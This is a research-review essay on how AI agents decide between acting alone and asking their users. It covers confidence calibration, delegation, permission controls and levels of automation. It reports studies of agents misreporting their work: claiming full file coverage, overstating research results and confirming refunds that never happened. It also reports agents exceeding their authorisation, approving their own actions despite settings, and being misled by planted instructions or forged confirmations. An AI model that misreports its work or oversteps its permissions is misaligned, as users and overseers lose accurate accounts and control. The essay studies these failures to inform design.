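Every model was overconfident, but the gap between confidence and success rate depends heavily on how hard the tasks were. A model that always gave its confidence as 0.9 would be badly overconfident on open conjectures but perfectly calibrated on tasks it completes nine times in ten. Newer models may therefore appear better calibrated just because they succeed more often. For the same reason, a 51-point gap on unsolved mathematics is weak evidence of how well calibrated an assistant would be when finding a free hour in a calendar.

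How well the estimates rank tasks is more informative, and here the two tests differ. In the programming test, estimates made after reading the code had an AUROC of 0.51 to 0.58, barely better than guessing. On the conjectures, the AUROC was 0.714. The model solved three of the eight problems it rated between 0.80 and 0.89, but only two of the 42 it rated between 0.50 and 0.59. Its ratings were far too high, but they would have helped someone decide which problems to try first. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) likewise concludes that agents' stated confidence is useful for ranking but needs recalibration before anyone treats it as a probability.

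More information didn't reliably improve the estimates. In one of the programming tasks, the estimated chance of success was 45 per cent before the attempt, because the agent would need to know an exact setting in the Chromium browser. After reading plausible-looking code, the reviewing agent raised the estimate to 82 per cent, but the code failed. For all three models, estimates made before the attempt ranked tasks slightly better than later ones, although 100 tasks are too few to be sure of the difference.

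A fall in a system's confidence may be a poor signal for a handover. Kaddour and colleagues found that confidence fell during 97 per cent of Claude's attempts and 71 per cent of GPT's, and by similar amounts whether the attempt succeeded or failed. A product that handed over whenever confidence dropped would have interrupted the user during most of the successful attempts too.

Longer reasoning doesn't reliably fix this either. *System1-Arena* (2026) finds that on short decisions, more thinking can improve accuracy but worsen Brier scores, because they penalise confident mistakes heavily.

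### Reports of finished work

In agentive mode the user isn't watching, so they rely on the agent's report of what it did. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, tested whether such reports are true. They asked 12 models to review collections of files, for example to audit a billing service or plan a team's work, and checked each run's record to see which files the agent had opened. They counted a file as covered if the agent had seen even one line unique to it.

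By that lenient standard, the agents missed at least one file in 67.9 per cent of 1,140 runs. In 80.4 per cent of the incomplete runs, the agent either claimed full coverage or didn't mention the gap in its report. Claude Opus 5 disclosed the gap in 25 of its 61 incomplete reviews and GPT-5.6 Sol in three of 59. Agents that falsely claimed full coverage missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file.

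Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, found similar problems in a much longer task. Their research group, Epoch AI, gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of GPU time to invent a method for training language models, then compared the results with a recent human method that neither model had seen. Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain, after an adjustment for its slower training, and Fable 5 achieved none.

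Both write-ups overstated the results. The agents had repeated nearly identical training runs, which gave them more chances to get a good score by luck. Fable 5 mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol left them out. Both also presented ideas from existing work as more original than they were. Epoch's researchers had to check every result themselves. This was a single research problem, but it shows that an agent can mislead its user without stating anything directly false.

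Outside checks may help. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined simulated customer service in which agents sometimes told customers that a refund or booking had gone through when it hadn't. These false reports made up 45 per cent of failures in airline tasks and 47 per cent in retail, but only 3 per cent in telecoms, where the simulated customer could verify the result. The telecoms tasks differed in other ways too, so the check may not explain the whole difference.

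After moving a meeting, a scheduling assistant can easily check its work by rereading the calendar and confirming that the invitation is in the sent mail before it reports success. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) describes a case in which Gemini 3.1 Pro skipped this kind of check. It submitted a product return, received a forged confirmation and finished without looking at the order's status.

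### Improving the estimates

One approach is to make several attempts and choose the best. Suvarna and colleagues had the small model Qwen3.5-9B try each task 32 times. On the easier set of tasks, a single attempt succeeded 42 per cent of the time, and at least one of the 32 succeeded on 85 per cent of tasks. When GLM-5.2 chose among the attempts, it chose a correct one on 64.6 per cent of tasks, about half of the possible improvement over a single attempt. An assistant could use this method to draft a message, but not for actions that take effect on every attempt, such as sending a colleague an invitation.

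Models with the same bias can agree and all be wrong, so their agreement is not a reliable sign that they are right. Kaddour and colleagues found that before the attempts, all three models predicted the same outcome, success or failure, for 87 per cent of tasks, but only 13 per cent of those shared predictions were correct.

When Kaddour and colleagues told the reviewing agent to look for bugs before giving an estimate, calibration error fell from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. For GPT, though, the instruction lowered confidence about equally for good and bad code. Simple recalibration of the ordinary estimates reduced the error to 0.01.

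Developers can also train a model to give better estimates. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, had a small model state its confidence $c$ at every step of a simulated household task. If $Y$ is 1 when the whole task eventually succeeds and 0 when it fails, the reward for each estimate is:

$$1 - (c - Y)^2$$

The average reward is highest when $c$ equals the true probability of success, so overstating confidence lowers it. In the main test, which added a small term to keep estimates away from the extremes, training cut calibration error from 0.42 to below 0.12 without reducing the success rate. The trained agent could identify from the start which tasks it was likely to fail, but was worse at recognising when an attempt at a feasible task was going wrong. That weakness matters for handing over partway through a task, but not for choosing a starting mode.

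Another option is to train a separate model to estimate the agent's confidence, without changing the agent itself. In *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026) feed measurements from the agent's whole run to a simple model, which improved both calibration and ranking across eight benchmarks.

*Conformal risk control* instead sets a threshold directly from a record of harmful and harmless actions. Feng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *CORA*, apply it to agents that operate a phone. A separate model gives each proposed action a risk score $s$, and the agent acts alone only if the score is no higher than a threshold $\tau$. Given $n$ past actions, where $\ell_i$ is 1 if action $i$ was harmful and 0 otherwise, the method picks the highest $\tau$ that satisfies:

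$$\frac{1}{n+1}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell_i \cdot \mathbb{1}\{s_i \le \tau\} + 1\right) \le \alpha$$

The sum counts the harmful actions that the threshold would have let through, and $\alpha$ is the user's risk budget. With 999 past actions and a budget of 1 per cent, the threshold may let through at most nine harmful ones. With fewer than 99 past actions, no threshold meets that budget, even if none of the actions was harmful.

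The guarantee holds even if the risk scores are badly calibrated, because poor scores only make the agent stop more often. Feng and colleagues say a 1 per cent budget means that no more than 1 per cent of autonomous actions are harmful. But their formula gives a weaker guarantee, because it limits harmful autonomous actions to 1 per cent of all proposed actions. If the agent acts alone on half of its proposals, up to 2 per cent of those actions could be harmful. The guarantee also assumes that future actions resemble past ones, which may stop being true when the user changes jobs. Feng and colleagues propose reweighting the past examples to allow for some of these changes.

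Even a perfect probability is useful only if the agent applies the right threshold to it. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave eight models decisions such as predicting hotel cancellations, and told them how accurate a prediction was likely to be. GPT-5-mini was as likely to act as to refer the decision to a person when the stated accuracy was about 53 per cent. For GPT-5-nano, that point was about 91 per cent. The researchers then trained a small model to compare the harm of a mistake with the burden of asking a person, and it chose correctly almost every time. When it wasn't told the accuracy, it made up its own figures and was right about 84 per cent of the time, so it still needed a reliable probability even though it had learned the calculation.

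### Knowing what the user wants

An agent that is unsure what the user wants can ask, but agents have often failed to do so. *AgentAbstain* (2026) reviews earlier experiments in which models asked too few questions, a problem that worsened as conversations went on, and made up missing details when using tools.

*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when different parts of an instruction are missing or ambiguous. It has seven versions of each of 48 tasks. One version is complete, and the others leave out or blur the goal, the context or the constraints. For example, a request to count the lines in a file becomes a request for a suitable summary. Five models, each running in four agent programs, produced 20,160 runs.

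When the goal was unclear, agents' task completion fell by 57.2 percentage points. Some of these runs stopped to ask for information, which may have been the right thing to do. When the constraints were unclear, completion fell by only 2.1 points, but compliance with the constraints fell by 73 points because agents broke rules they didn't know about or had misread. The test counts violations of unstated rules, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean that an agent ignored its instructions. The results still show why users can't rely on an agent to ask about every rule they forgot to mention.

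Because Huang and colleagues didn't answer the agents' questions, they estimated the effect of answers by replacing each run containing a question with the same agent's results on the complete version of the task. By this estimate, answers would have let agents finish much of the work they had left incomplete, but most of the constraint violations would have remained because agents seldom asked questions in the runs where they broke a rule. For example, if a user never mentions that Friday mornings are for childcare, a calendar agent may correctly carry out a request to move a meeting but choose Friday at ten.

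Telling a model to ask more clarifying questions isn't enough. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) found that prompted models either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to be useful. They instead trained a model with one reward for asking only when a request was ambiguous and another for asking questions whose answers made the correct response more likely.

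Another trained agent, described in *CLEAT* (2026), asked for clarification on 85.6 per cent of vague instructions and correctly judged whether to ask in 83.95 per cent of cases overall. That is good enough to make asking useful, though the agent still gets about one decision in six wrong. These tests measure whether an instruction is complete, which is only part of knowing what someone wants. For example, "Keep Thursday afternoons free for clients" is clear, but the user may still want an exception this week.

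### Knowing what the user has authorised

Zhang, Li and colleagues at Northeastern University, Carnegie Mellon University and the University of North Carolina studied authorisation directly in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (October 2026). They collected 44 documented cases in which an agent had exceeded its instructions and developed them into 286 tasks in areas such as office work, travel, finance and healthcare. In one task, the user asks an agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum. The agent may read the forum but not post from the user's account.

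Each task specifies the user's instruction, what counts as completing it and which actions lie outside it. An agent oversteps if it takes any of those outside actions, even if no harm follows. The test environment doesn't block the forbidden actions, because an agent may be able to delete a file without having permission to. The agent can complete every task without overstepping.

Four models, each tested at two levels of reasoning effort and in three agent programs, overstepped in 19.2 per cent of 6,864 runs. The rate ranged from 10.5 per cent for one GPT-5.6 Sol configuration to 26.6 per cent for one with GLM 5.3. It may be lower for everyday errands, because Zhang and colleagues built the tasks from cases where agents had already overstepped. Their conclusion that a user who delegates five tasks can expect an agent to overstep in one of them therefore goes too far. However, the test may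 also miss some overstepping, because it counts only the forbidden actions listed in advance.

Agents overstepped almost as often at high reasoning effort (19.1 per cent) as at low effort (19.3 per cent). Defences against attackers won't solve the whole problem, because agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressures, such as those arising from a message or a file, than when someone had planted malicious instructions (23.5 per cent against 17.6 per cent in matched tasks).

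Agents overstepped less often when they consulted the user before finishing (14.0 per cent) than when they didn't (21.6 per cent). The association remained after adjusting for the model, agent program, reasoning effort and type of task. But Zhang and colleagues didn't randomly assign agents to ask, so asking may not explain the whole difference. The simulated user also refused every forbidden action an agent proposed, whereas a busy person might approve one without reading it.

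Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, built 648 tasks that each offered a permitted route and a tempting unauthorised shortcut. For 86.18 per cent of the tasks, at least one run succeeded without overstepping. Agents can usually do the work within their authority, but they may not do so every time.

### Showing the user the number

A product could also display its confidence and let the user decide. In a 2020 experiment, Yunfeng Zhang and others found that confidence scores could help people trust a system when it was likely to be right and doubt it when it wasn't. Andersson and Elmqvist recount in *Material for Thought* (2026) that the scores did not improve joint decisions when the person and the system tended to make mistakes on the same cases. People who see a low score then have reason to doubt the system, but they can't judge the case any better themselves.

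Later work gave little reason to expect that more information would fix this. Andersson and Elmqvist cite a 2021 study by Bansal and others in which explanations did no better than a confidence score alone, and made people more likely to agree with the system whether it was right or wrong. They also cite a meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and others, which found that people working with AI performed worse on average than whichever of the two did better alone. The losses came in tasks where people chose among options, while there were gains in tasks where they created something.

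How useful a scheduling assistant's confidence display is probably depends on which kind of confidence it shows. The user may be no better than the assistant at working out a time zone, but can say at once whether they want a meeting moved, so a message such as "I'm not sure you want this moved" would be more useful than an overall confidence score of 72 per cent.

### When confidence can change the mode

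An AI system's confidence in an answer can already help a product choose between acting and asking, if the designer has recalibrated it on the same kind of task. The evidence is stronger for using confidence to choose a mode at the start than for using it to change modes partway through. When software can check the result, such as whether an hour is free or an invitation was sent, that check is a better basis for deciding than the agent's estimate.

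An AI system's confidence about what its user wants is good enough for deciding whether to ask about an incomplete instruction, but using it to decide whether to act requires evidence from the product's own users. If an assistant moves meetings, the moves that users reverse provide some evidence, but a user who doesn't reverse a move may not have noticed it. A better test would be to pick a random tenth of the moves the assistant was about to make alone, ask the user about those instead, and compare the answers with the assistant's confidence ratings. About 50 answers would be enough to tell whether users want 70 per cent of such moves or 90 per cent. At five moves a week, one user would take nearly two years to give that many answers. A company could pool answers from many users, but a threshold that suits the average user could still be wrong for someone who hates having meetings moved.

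An assistant shouldn't yet act just because it is confident that it has permission. Zhang and colleagues measured what agents did, not how sure they were that they had permission, so their results can't show whether a confidence rating of 0.95 would be reliable. An assistant can check a recorded list of permissions and ask the user about anything the list doesn't cover. To find out whether agents could do without the list, researchers would need to have them estimate the probability that they have permission before each action, then compare those estimates with the user's rulings. Researchers could also make agents consult the user in a random half of the runs, which would show how much of the difference between 14.0 and 21.6 per cent comes from asking.

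## The case for letting the user choose, and what users want to hand over

A scheduling assistant has to estimate whether its user would like a meeting moved, but the user already knows. A designer could therefore let the user choose the mode, so that the assistant acts alone only while the user permits it. Supporters of this view argue mainly that people can take responsibility only for software they understand and control, which can be true even if users sometimes choose badly.

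### Shneiderman against Maes

Ben Shneiderman, who had warned that early agents would leave people feeling they had lost control, debated Pattie Maes at two conferences in 1997. Shneiderman and Maes's *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (1997) contains excerpts from the debates. Shneiderman defended *direct manipulation*, his 1982 term for interfaces in which users point at what they want, see the result immediately and can reverse each step. One example, FilmFinder, displayed 1,500 films as dots on a chart of release year against popularity. Films disappeared as the user dragged sliders, and titles appeared once fewer than 25 films were left.

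Shneiderman argued that people accept an outcome as their own when they can see their options and predict what each action will do. He thought that talk of intelligent agents undermines this by encouraging people to blame the computer for failures that programmers or operators caused. He also thought that users want to feel they did the job themselves, and that designers who imagine a clever agent tend to neglect the controls people need to supervise it.

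Someone borrowed Shneiderman's camera to photograph the second debate. Its autofocus works only on the centre of the frame, so it focused on a poster behind the stage, and almost all the pictures were unusable. Shneiderman suggested that he might share the blame with the photographer and the manufacturer, because he had given no instructions. Even a simple automatic feature can leave a user responsible for a result they didn't know how to control.

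Maes replied that the web was too large and disorganised to display on a chart, that most of its users had no training, and that people had more to keep track of than they could attend to. Even if a car had a perfect interface for repairing the engine, Maes would still want a mechanic to do it. Delegating means giving up control of the details, which is acceptable if the result is good enough. In Kasbah, an experimental marketplace at MIT, a seller could have an agent haggle over a CD, with instructions to ask $12, accept no less than $9, and hold out for most of two months before lowering the price.

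By the end, Maes and Shneiderman had moved closer. Maes agreed that users must be able to understand an agent and bypass it. Shneiderman accepted software that adapts out of sight, as a car engine adjusts to the temperature while the pedal keeps working the same way. Maes attributed much of their remaining disagreement to the different problems they had studied. Shneiderman worked mostly with professionals and orderly data, whereas Maes built agents for untrained people and for tasks where mistakes do little harm. Shneiderman warned that operators in cockpits and control rooms who can't predict what an automatic system will do are likely to switch it off in an emergency, even if it could have helped.

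Shneiderman's concession doesn't extend to an assistant that chooses its own mode. An engine's adjustments never change what the pedal does, but an assistant that asked last week and acts today has changed the behavior its user needs to predict. Better learning could make its choices more accurate without making them more predictable. This is the best argument for letting the user choose the mode, and it is strongest when the assistant's actions affect other people, because the user has to answer to those people for what it does.

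### Delegating from a playbook

Switching between modes by hand would be tiresome if the user had to specify everything. Miller and Parasuraman (2007), in *Designing flexible interaction between humans and automation*, propose copying how people delegate to each other. A sports coach can start a long series of actions by naming one play from the team's playbook, or change a single part of that play. The person and the system similarly need a shared model of the task, broken down into smaller and smaller parts, so that the person can hand over the whole task or specify any part of it.

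Miller and Parasuraman also redefine a level of automation as a pattern of roles and authorisations across these parts. For example, a scheduling assistant might have full authority to search for free hours and permission to draft messages, but no permission to send them. A single level for the whole assistant would not describe this arrangement well.

A user can delegate in at least five ways, and can combine them:

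| What the user provides | Example for the scheduling assistant |
|---|---|
| A goal | Find an hour with the designer this week |
| A full or partial plan | Ask the designer for times, then book a room, then send the invitation |
| A prohibition | Never write to a client without asking |
| A requirement | Leave 15 minutes between calls |
| A priority | Client calls matter more than internal meetings |

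Language models make this kind of delegation much easier, because users can give instructions in ordinary sentences. But the models also make it harder to tell whether the system has broken down the task in the same way as the user. In a traditional playbook, both sides know exactly what a play includes, whereas an instruction like "Sort out Thursday" leaves it unclear whether the system should cancel lunch.

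*A Flexible Delegation-Type Interface Enhances System Performance in Human Supervision* (2005) describes three experiments with a simple playbook. Participants supervised up to eight simulated robots in a game of capture the flag against an equal number of opponents. Depending on the interface, they could use automated plays, set each robot's route by hand, or do both. The flexible interface, which allowed both, improved the combined performance of the person and robots. A computer model of the task closely reproduced the changes in workload between interfaces.

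These experiments support letting people choose how much to delegate, but they don't compare the person's choices with a system's. The steering experiment by Melman and colleagues did make that comparison, and drivers performed better when the car switched for them. But steering leaves little time to think about settings, so choosing is probably a greater burden for a driver than for someone arranging next week's meetings.

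Researchers could settle the matter for scheduling by giving people three versions of the same assistant: one that changes its own mode, one that lets the user change the mode, and one that recommends a change for the user to accept or refuse. They should count unwanted moves, measure the time people spend on settings as well as on scheduling, and record how many people still use the assistant after a month. The version that changes its own mode should rely on its own imperfect estimates, unlike the car in the steering experiment.

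### The controls users have now

The simplest control is a single setting, such as the "autonomy dial" that Smashing Magazine recommends. It is easy to understand, but it combines permissions that a user may want to set separately. Someone might let an assistant read all their mail but not send any. *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (2026) outlines a personal agent with separate autonomy settings for ten activities, including reading, writing, messaging and spending. The user sees one number, which selects a preset combination of these settings.

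Meta's personal agent, Muse, has more detailed controls. It works across a person's apps from its own secure computer, and Meta promises in *Introducing Muse* (2026) that each person decides how much access it gets. According to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026), users can allow reading without writing and limit a permission to one task, service, transaction or period of time. A separate system called Sentinel then allows each action Muse proposes, blocks it or sends it to the user for approval.

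However, Meta doesn't let users choose the mode for purchases. GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026) reports that Muse must ask before each one, even when the user has linked the shop and payment details are on file.

Detailed permissions don't guarantee that users will know what they have allowed. In *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents*, Sood (2026) describes how Muse handled a Facebook Marketplace listing for Matt Robb. Muse negotiated with a buyer, agreed a price, gave out Robb's address and arranged a pickup without Robb realising that someone was coming. Meta began an investigation, and in late September it was still unclear whether Muse had exceeded its permissions or acted within them. If it acted within them, the incident is even more awkward for advocates of user choice, because Robb was surprised even though the controls worked as designed.

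In OpenAI's products, several people may share the choice. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* explains that users' settings determine when ChatGPT may read from a connected account or act through it, but can't override an employer's policies. *Workspace agents security overview* adds that agents built for a company's workspace need human approval before they change anything, unless the agent's author configures them differently. A colleague who uses the agent is bound by the author's choice. OpenAI's personal agents, called Dots, also need approval for some actions.

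Michael and Roesner of the University of Washington tried out five products from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026 to check whether such settings do what users would expect (*How Agents Ask for Permission*, 2026).

| Product | What the user could choose | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Claude chatbot | "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked" for each permission | Sometimes approved its own actions under "Needs approval" |
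| Claude Cowork | Whether to grant access, for example to a folder | Had no setting for taking access back from an existing session |
| ChatGPT | Whether to allow each action that needed permission | Offered no way to approve actions in advance |
| ChatGPT agent mode | Nothing for its remote browser | Opened Gmail without asking |
| Codex | Approval prompts or an automated reviewer | Applied the reviewer to every tool in the session or none |

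The Claude chatbot, for example, created an email draft without asking, although the user had selected "Needs approval". When Michael and Roesner asked why, it replied that it had inferred permission from their request. A draft does little harm, but no setting made Claude always ask first. The user could only block the tool or accept that Claude would sometimes act without asking.

Companies change these products quickly, so some of the problems may be gone. OpenAI's help page, for instance, now mentions account-wide defaults. But the walkthrough still shows that a product can display many approval prompts and give its user little control over when they appear.

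Many products also limit choice once a task is under way. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 deployed systems, found that chat assistants usually wait for the user after each set of actions, while browser agents offer few chances to step in. Browser Use's agent and Perplexity's Comet gave users no way to take part during a task. Users could stop most agents, but stopping is a poor substitute for changing the mode. If an assistant has written to three of five people about a new meeting time, its user may want to approve the last two messages rather than abandon the task.

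### Letting the system suggest a change

A product can combine the user's authority with the system's information about the current situation. In the design with ten autonomy settings, the agent may lower its own autonomy when uncertainty or risk rises, but needs authorisation from its owner or an outside policy to exceed a ceiling the owner has set. A scheduling assistant built this way could start asking about one-to-ones when uncertainty rose, but it could not start moving client calls without authorisation just because it had handled one-to-ones well for a month.

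This is a sensible rule for permissions, because an unexpected question usually does less harm than an unexpected action. But too much caution also causes problems. Kaddour and colleagues found that an agent's confidence often falls during attempts that go on to succeed, so a user who leaves the assistant to work for an afternoon may return to find that it has only waited. The user therefore needs a way to refuse the reduction as well as the increase.

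*Hedwig* (2026) describes a coding agent that learns how often to consult the developer using it. The agent records which commands the developer approves or rejects and how they edit its proposals, then turns this history into written rules for its own behaviour. A product can show such rules to the user, who may spot a mistaken one immediately. Hedwig is a prototype and had not yet been tested in a user study.

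Without that step, learning from approvals can turn one decision into a standing permission. For example, a person who approves one Friday meeting hasn't agreed to work every Friday. Michael and Roesner also reviewed 21 research systems for managing agents' permissions, and only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission later. Two others updated their rules from the user's choices but had no way to prevent or reverse the update. It would be better for the assistant to tell its user that they have approved its last ten requests to move one-to-one meetings, ask whether it can move them without approval in future, and leave the rule unchanged if the user doesn't answer.

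### What workers want to hand over

User choice is less attractive if people don't know which tasks they want to delegate. The largest body of evidence on this comes from a Stanford University study, *Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025), which surveyed 1,500 workers in 104 American occupations between January and May 2025. The workers rated 844 tasks from their own jobs, all of which a person can do on a computer. Before answering, they talked about their work in a short recorded interview and considered whether they enjoyed each task and worried about losing their job. 52 AI experts also judged how well current systems could do the same tasks.

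Workers rated how much they would want an AI system to do a task if the system could do it completely, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("entirely"). The average rating was above 3 ("moderately") for 46.1 per cent of tasks. Shao and colleagues describe these ratings as positive attitudes, but only 7.1 per cent of tasks averaged 4 ("a lot") or more. About 6.2 per cent averaged 2 ("slightly") or less.

Most tasks therefore got a middling score, but the averages don't show why. Workers may all want moderate help, which would favour assistance, or half may want to hand over the task while the rest want to keep it, which would favour letting each person choose. The averages are also based on few ratings, at most about eight per task.

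The reasons people gave are easier to interpret. Workers cited freeing up time for more valuable work in 69.4 per cent of the responses at 3 or above, and repetitiveness in 46.6 per cent. They were less willing to give up tasks they enjoyed or whose loss might threaten their job. In arts, design and media, only 17.1 per cent of tasks averaged above 3, and several people who welcomed help with research or project management ruled out having AI create content.

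How much workers wanted a task automated was only weakly correlated with how capable experts thought AI was at it (0.17, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). A designer who automates whatever AI does well will therefore often automate work that people would rather keep. When Shao and colleagues matched start-ups funded by the investment firm Y Combinator to the tasks their products addressed, 41 per cent of the matches were to tasks that workers had little desire to see automated.

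To measure how much people should stay involved, the study used a five-point Human Agency Scale:

- H1: the AI does the task entirely on its own.
- H2: the AI needs minimal human input.
- H3: the person and the AI are equal partners and do better together than either would alone.
- H4: the AI needs human input to complete the task.
- H5: the AI can't function without continuous human involvement.

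Workers and experts chose the same level of human involvement for only 26.9 per cent of tasks. For 47.5 per cent, workers chose a higher level than the experts considered necessary. Equal partnership was workers' most common choice in 47 of the 104 occupations.

Shao and colleagues asked workers how much collaboration "would be needed to complete this task effectively", but interpret the answers as how much involvement the workers want. Someone could answer H3 because they like being involved, or because they expect the AI to make mistakes. Expected mistakes probably account for a good part of the gap. Among the 28 per cent of participants who expressed worries about AI in their work, 45 per cent mentioned distrust of its accuracy or abilities and 23 per cent mentioned losing their jobs.

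Workers may want to keep doing a task because AI is unreliable at it, or because they enjoy it or take pride in it. AI has improved enormously since early 2025, and the first reason should weaken as systems become reliable, but the second may not. To separate the two, a survey could ask workers how much of a task they would still want to do if an AI system did it equally well with or without them.

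Shao and colleagues also found that the ten occupations whose workers most wanted automation accounted for only 1.26 per cent of use of Anthropic's Claude chatbot in December 2024 and January 2025. They took this as a sign that existing use doesn't reflect demand. That inference is hard to judge without knowing how many people work in those occupations. Use may also be low because the chatbot can't do some of the tasks that workers want automated.

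### What users choose in practice

Programmers provide better evidence of behaviour, because their tools let them work in several modes. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) covers almost 18,000 sessions with coding agents, collected from open-source developers who agreed to share their logs. In 25 per cent of sessions, the developer wrote all the code they kept and used the agent for other things, such as explaining existing code. In 41 per cent, the agent wrote more than 99 per cent of the code that was kept, a practice known as vibe coding. A tool with only one fixed mode would have suited many of these sessions badly.

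Developers' choices may not always have served them well. Vibe coding cost a median of $2.71 per 100 lines kept, compared with $0.92 when person and agent wrote the code together, and took about twice as long. The cost difference remained after the researchers adjusted for the type of request and project. Vibe coding also introduced about three times as many security vulnerabilities per line as joint work did. But the logs don't show what else developers did while the agent worked, and an hour of the agent's time may be worth paying for if it frees the developer to do something else.

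Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) studied how such choices change as users of Claude Code, its coding agent, gain experience. At the time, Claude Code asked users to approve each action by default. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, new users turned off all approval prompts in about 20 per cent of sessions, while people with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40 per cent. Interruptions also rose, from about 5 per cent of turns (a turn is one user request and the agent's work in response) to about 9 per cent.

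Anthropic also found that the longest stretches of uninterrupted work nearly doubled in three months, from under 25 minutes to over 45. The increase was smooth across model releases, which suggests that better models weren't the only cause. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask a question more than twice as often as users interrupted it.

In the Claude Code sessions studied in *SWE-chat*, the agent asked for clarification in about 3 per cent of turns, while users interrupted in 3.5 to 5.2 per cent, depending on how much of the code the agent wrote. Baumann and colleagues note that their figure for the agent's questions is much lower than Anthropic's. Both may be right, because the two studies covered different people and Anthropic's comparison concerned only the hardest tasks. Still, Anthropic's result doesn't justify assuming that an agent will usually ask before its user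 has to step in.

### Trust, fatigue or a restrictive default

Anthropic interprets its figures as a change in users' strategy as they gain experience. New users check each action before it happens, so they have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. In this interpretation, people gradually hand over more as they learn to trust the agent, which is what Maes hoped for when she let users set their own thresholds.

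People may instead have become tired of approval prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approve 97 per cent of them and that repeated requests lead people to stop paying close attention to what they approve. Michael and Roesner similarly warn that frequent prompts can make people grant more access than they intended. But experienced users interrupted more often, which suggests that people can tire of approving requests and still check the agent's work carefully. In *SWE-chat*, developers also corrected or rejected the agent's work after about 46 per cent of their own prompts, whether or not it wrote nearly all the code.

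Some users may have wanted fewer prompts from the start. Anthropic acknowledges that part of the increase may come from people changing a restrictive default to suit their preferences. A fifth of new users' sessions already ran without prompts, so many people didn't wait for a long record of good work from the system. Others may have taken weeks to discover the setting.

The comparison may also involve different kinds of people. It included only users who had joined after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it the following February. Anyone with 750 sessions had therefore averaged about five a day. Such heavy users probably differed from the average newcomer from the start, and people who distrusted the agent may have stopped using it long before their 750th session.

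A rough calculation helps to test whether turning off prompts could by itself explain the extra interruptions. Suppose users interrupt $a$ per cent of turns in sessions without prompts and $m$ per cent in other sessions, that these rates don't change with experience, and that both kinds of session have the same number of turns. Then:

$$0.2a + 0.8m = 5$$

$$0.4a + 0.6m = 9$$

The solution is $a = 21$ and $m = 1$, which means users would have to interrupt about one turn in five whenever prompts were off, and almost never otherwise. One in five seems too high, since *SWE-chat* reports 3.5 to 5.2 per cent. Experienced users probably also became readier to interrupt, or gave the agent harder work. Either explanation would fit Anthropic's account better than general inattention does, but neither shows that people notice the actions that matter most.

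To separate these explanations, researchers could explain every setting to new users on the first day, randomly assign them to start with frequent prompts, few prompts or none, and follow them for several months. If the default is the main obstacle, many of those who started with frequent prompts would turn them off immediately. If trust matters most, people would turn prompts off after the agent had worked well for a while and turn them back on after it made a serious mistake. If fatigue matters most, those with more prompts would turn them off sooner, even though the agent worked equally well for everyone.

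The researchers should also occasionally include a request that a careful person would refuse, with the harmful action disabled, to test whether people still read the requests. An easier first step would be to compare customers who joined just before Anthropic made auto mode the default with those who joined just after. That change replaced most prompts with an automated reviewer.

The answer would affect how far a product should rely on its users' settings. If people turn off prompts because they have come to trust the agent, the setting is good evidence of what they want, and a scheduling assistant should respect it. But if they do it to escape pointless questions, the setting is weak evidence of whether they would want the assistant to write to a client, and the designer should remove those questions before treating the setting as consent.

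## The case for fixing the mode by task and cost of error

A designer who can't tell what users mean by their settings can instead fix the mode for each step of a task before release. A scheduling assistant might always read mail on its own, always ask before it sends an invitation, and never cancel a client meeting. It would follow these rules regardless of how confident it was or how many prompts its user had approved that week.

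Users need to learn such rules only once, which meets Shneiderman's demand for software that people can predict. Fixed rules also make it clearer who is responsible for a mistake. If the assistant sends an invitation it should have asked about, the developer has failed to enforce the rule. If the user approved the invitation, the user shares the blame. If the rule let the assistant act alone, whoever wrote the rule has to defend it. But when an assistant acts because its confidence reached 0.79 on a day when its threshold was 0.78, perhaps nobody ever decided how to handle that kind of invitation.

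### Ten levels of automation

In 1978, while studying how people could control undersea vehicles remotely, Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank described ten ways to divide a decision between a person and a computer. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, made the list part of a wider method for choosing what to automate. The table applies the list to moving the weekly one-to-one.

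| Level | What the computer does | Moving the one-to-one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | The user finds an hour and writes to the colleague |
| 2 | Offers all the options | Lists every free hour |
| 3 | Narrows them to a few | Lists three |
| 4 | Suggests one | Suggests Friday at ten |
| 5 | Acts if the person approves | Sends the invitation once the user says yes |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | Sends it in ten minutes unless the user objects |
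| 7 | Acts, then always tells the person | Sends it and posts a notice |
| 8 | Acts, and tells the person only if asked | Sends it and keeps a log |
| 9 | Acts, and tells the person only if it decides to | Sends it and posts a notice only if it rates the change as important |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person | Sends it, with no way for the user to intervene |

Levels 2 to 4 are assistance, level 5 is the approval prompt, levels 6 to 9 are mostly agentive, and level 10 is automation. In *AI as Design Material*, a lecture for interaction design students, Mutlu points out that up to level 5 nothing happens unless the person acts, but from level 6 the system acts unless the person stops it. He also notes that from level 8 the system no longer reports everything it does.

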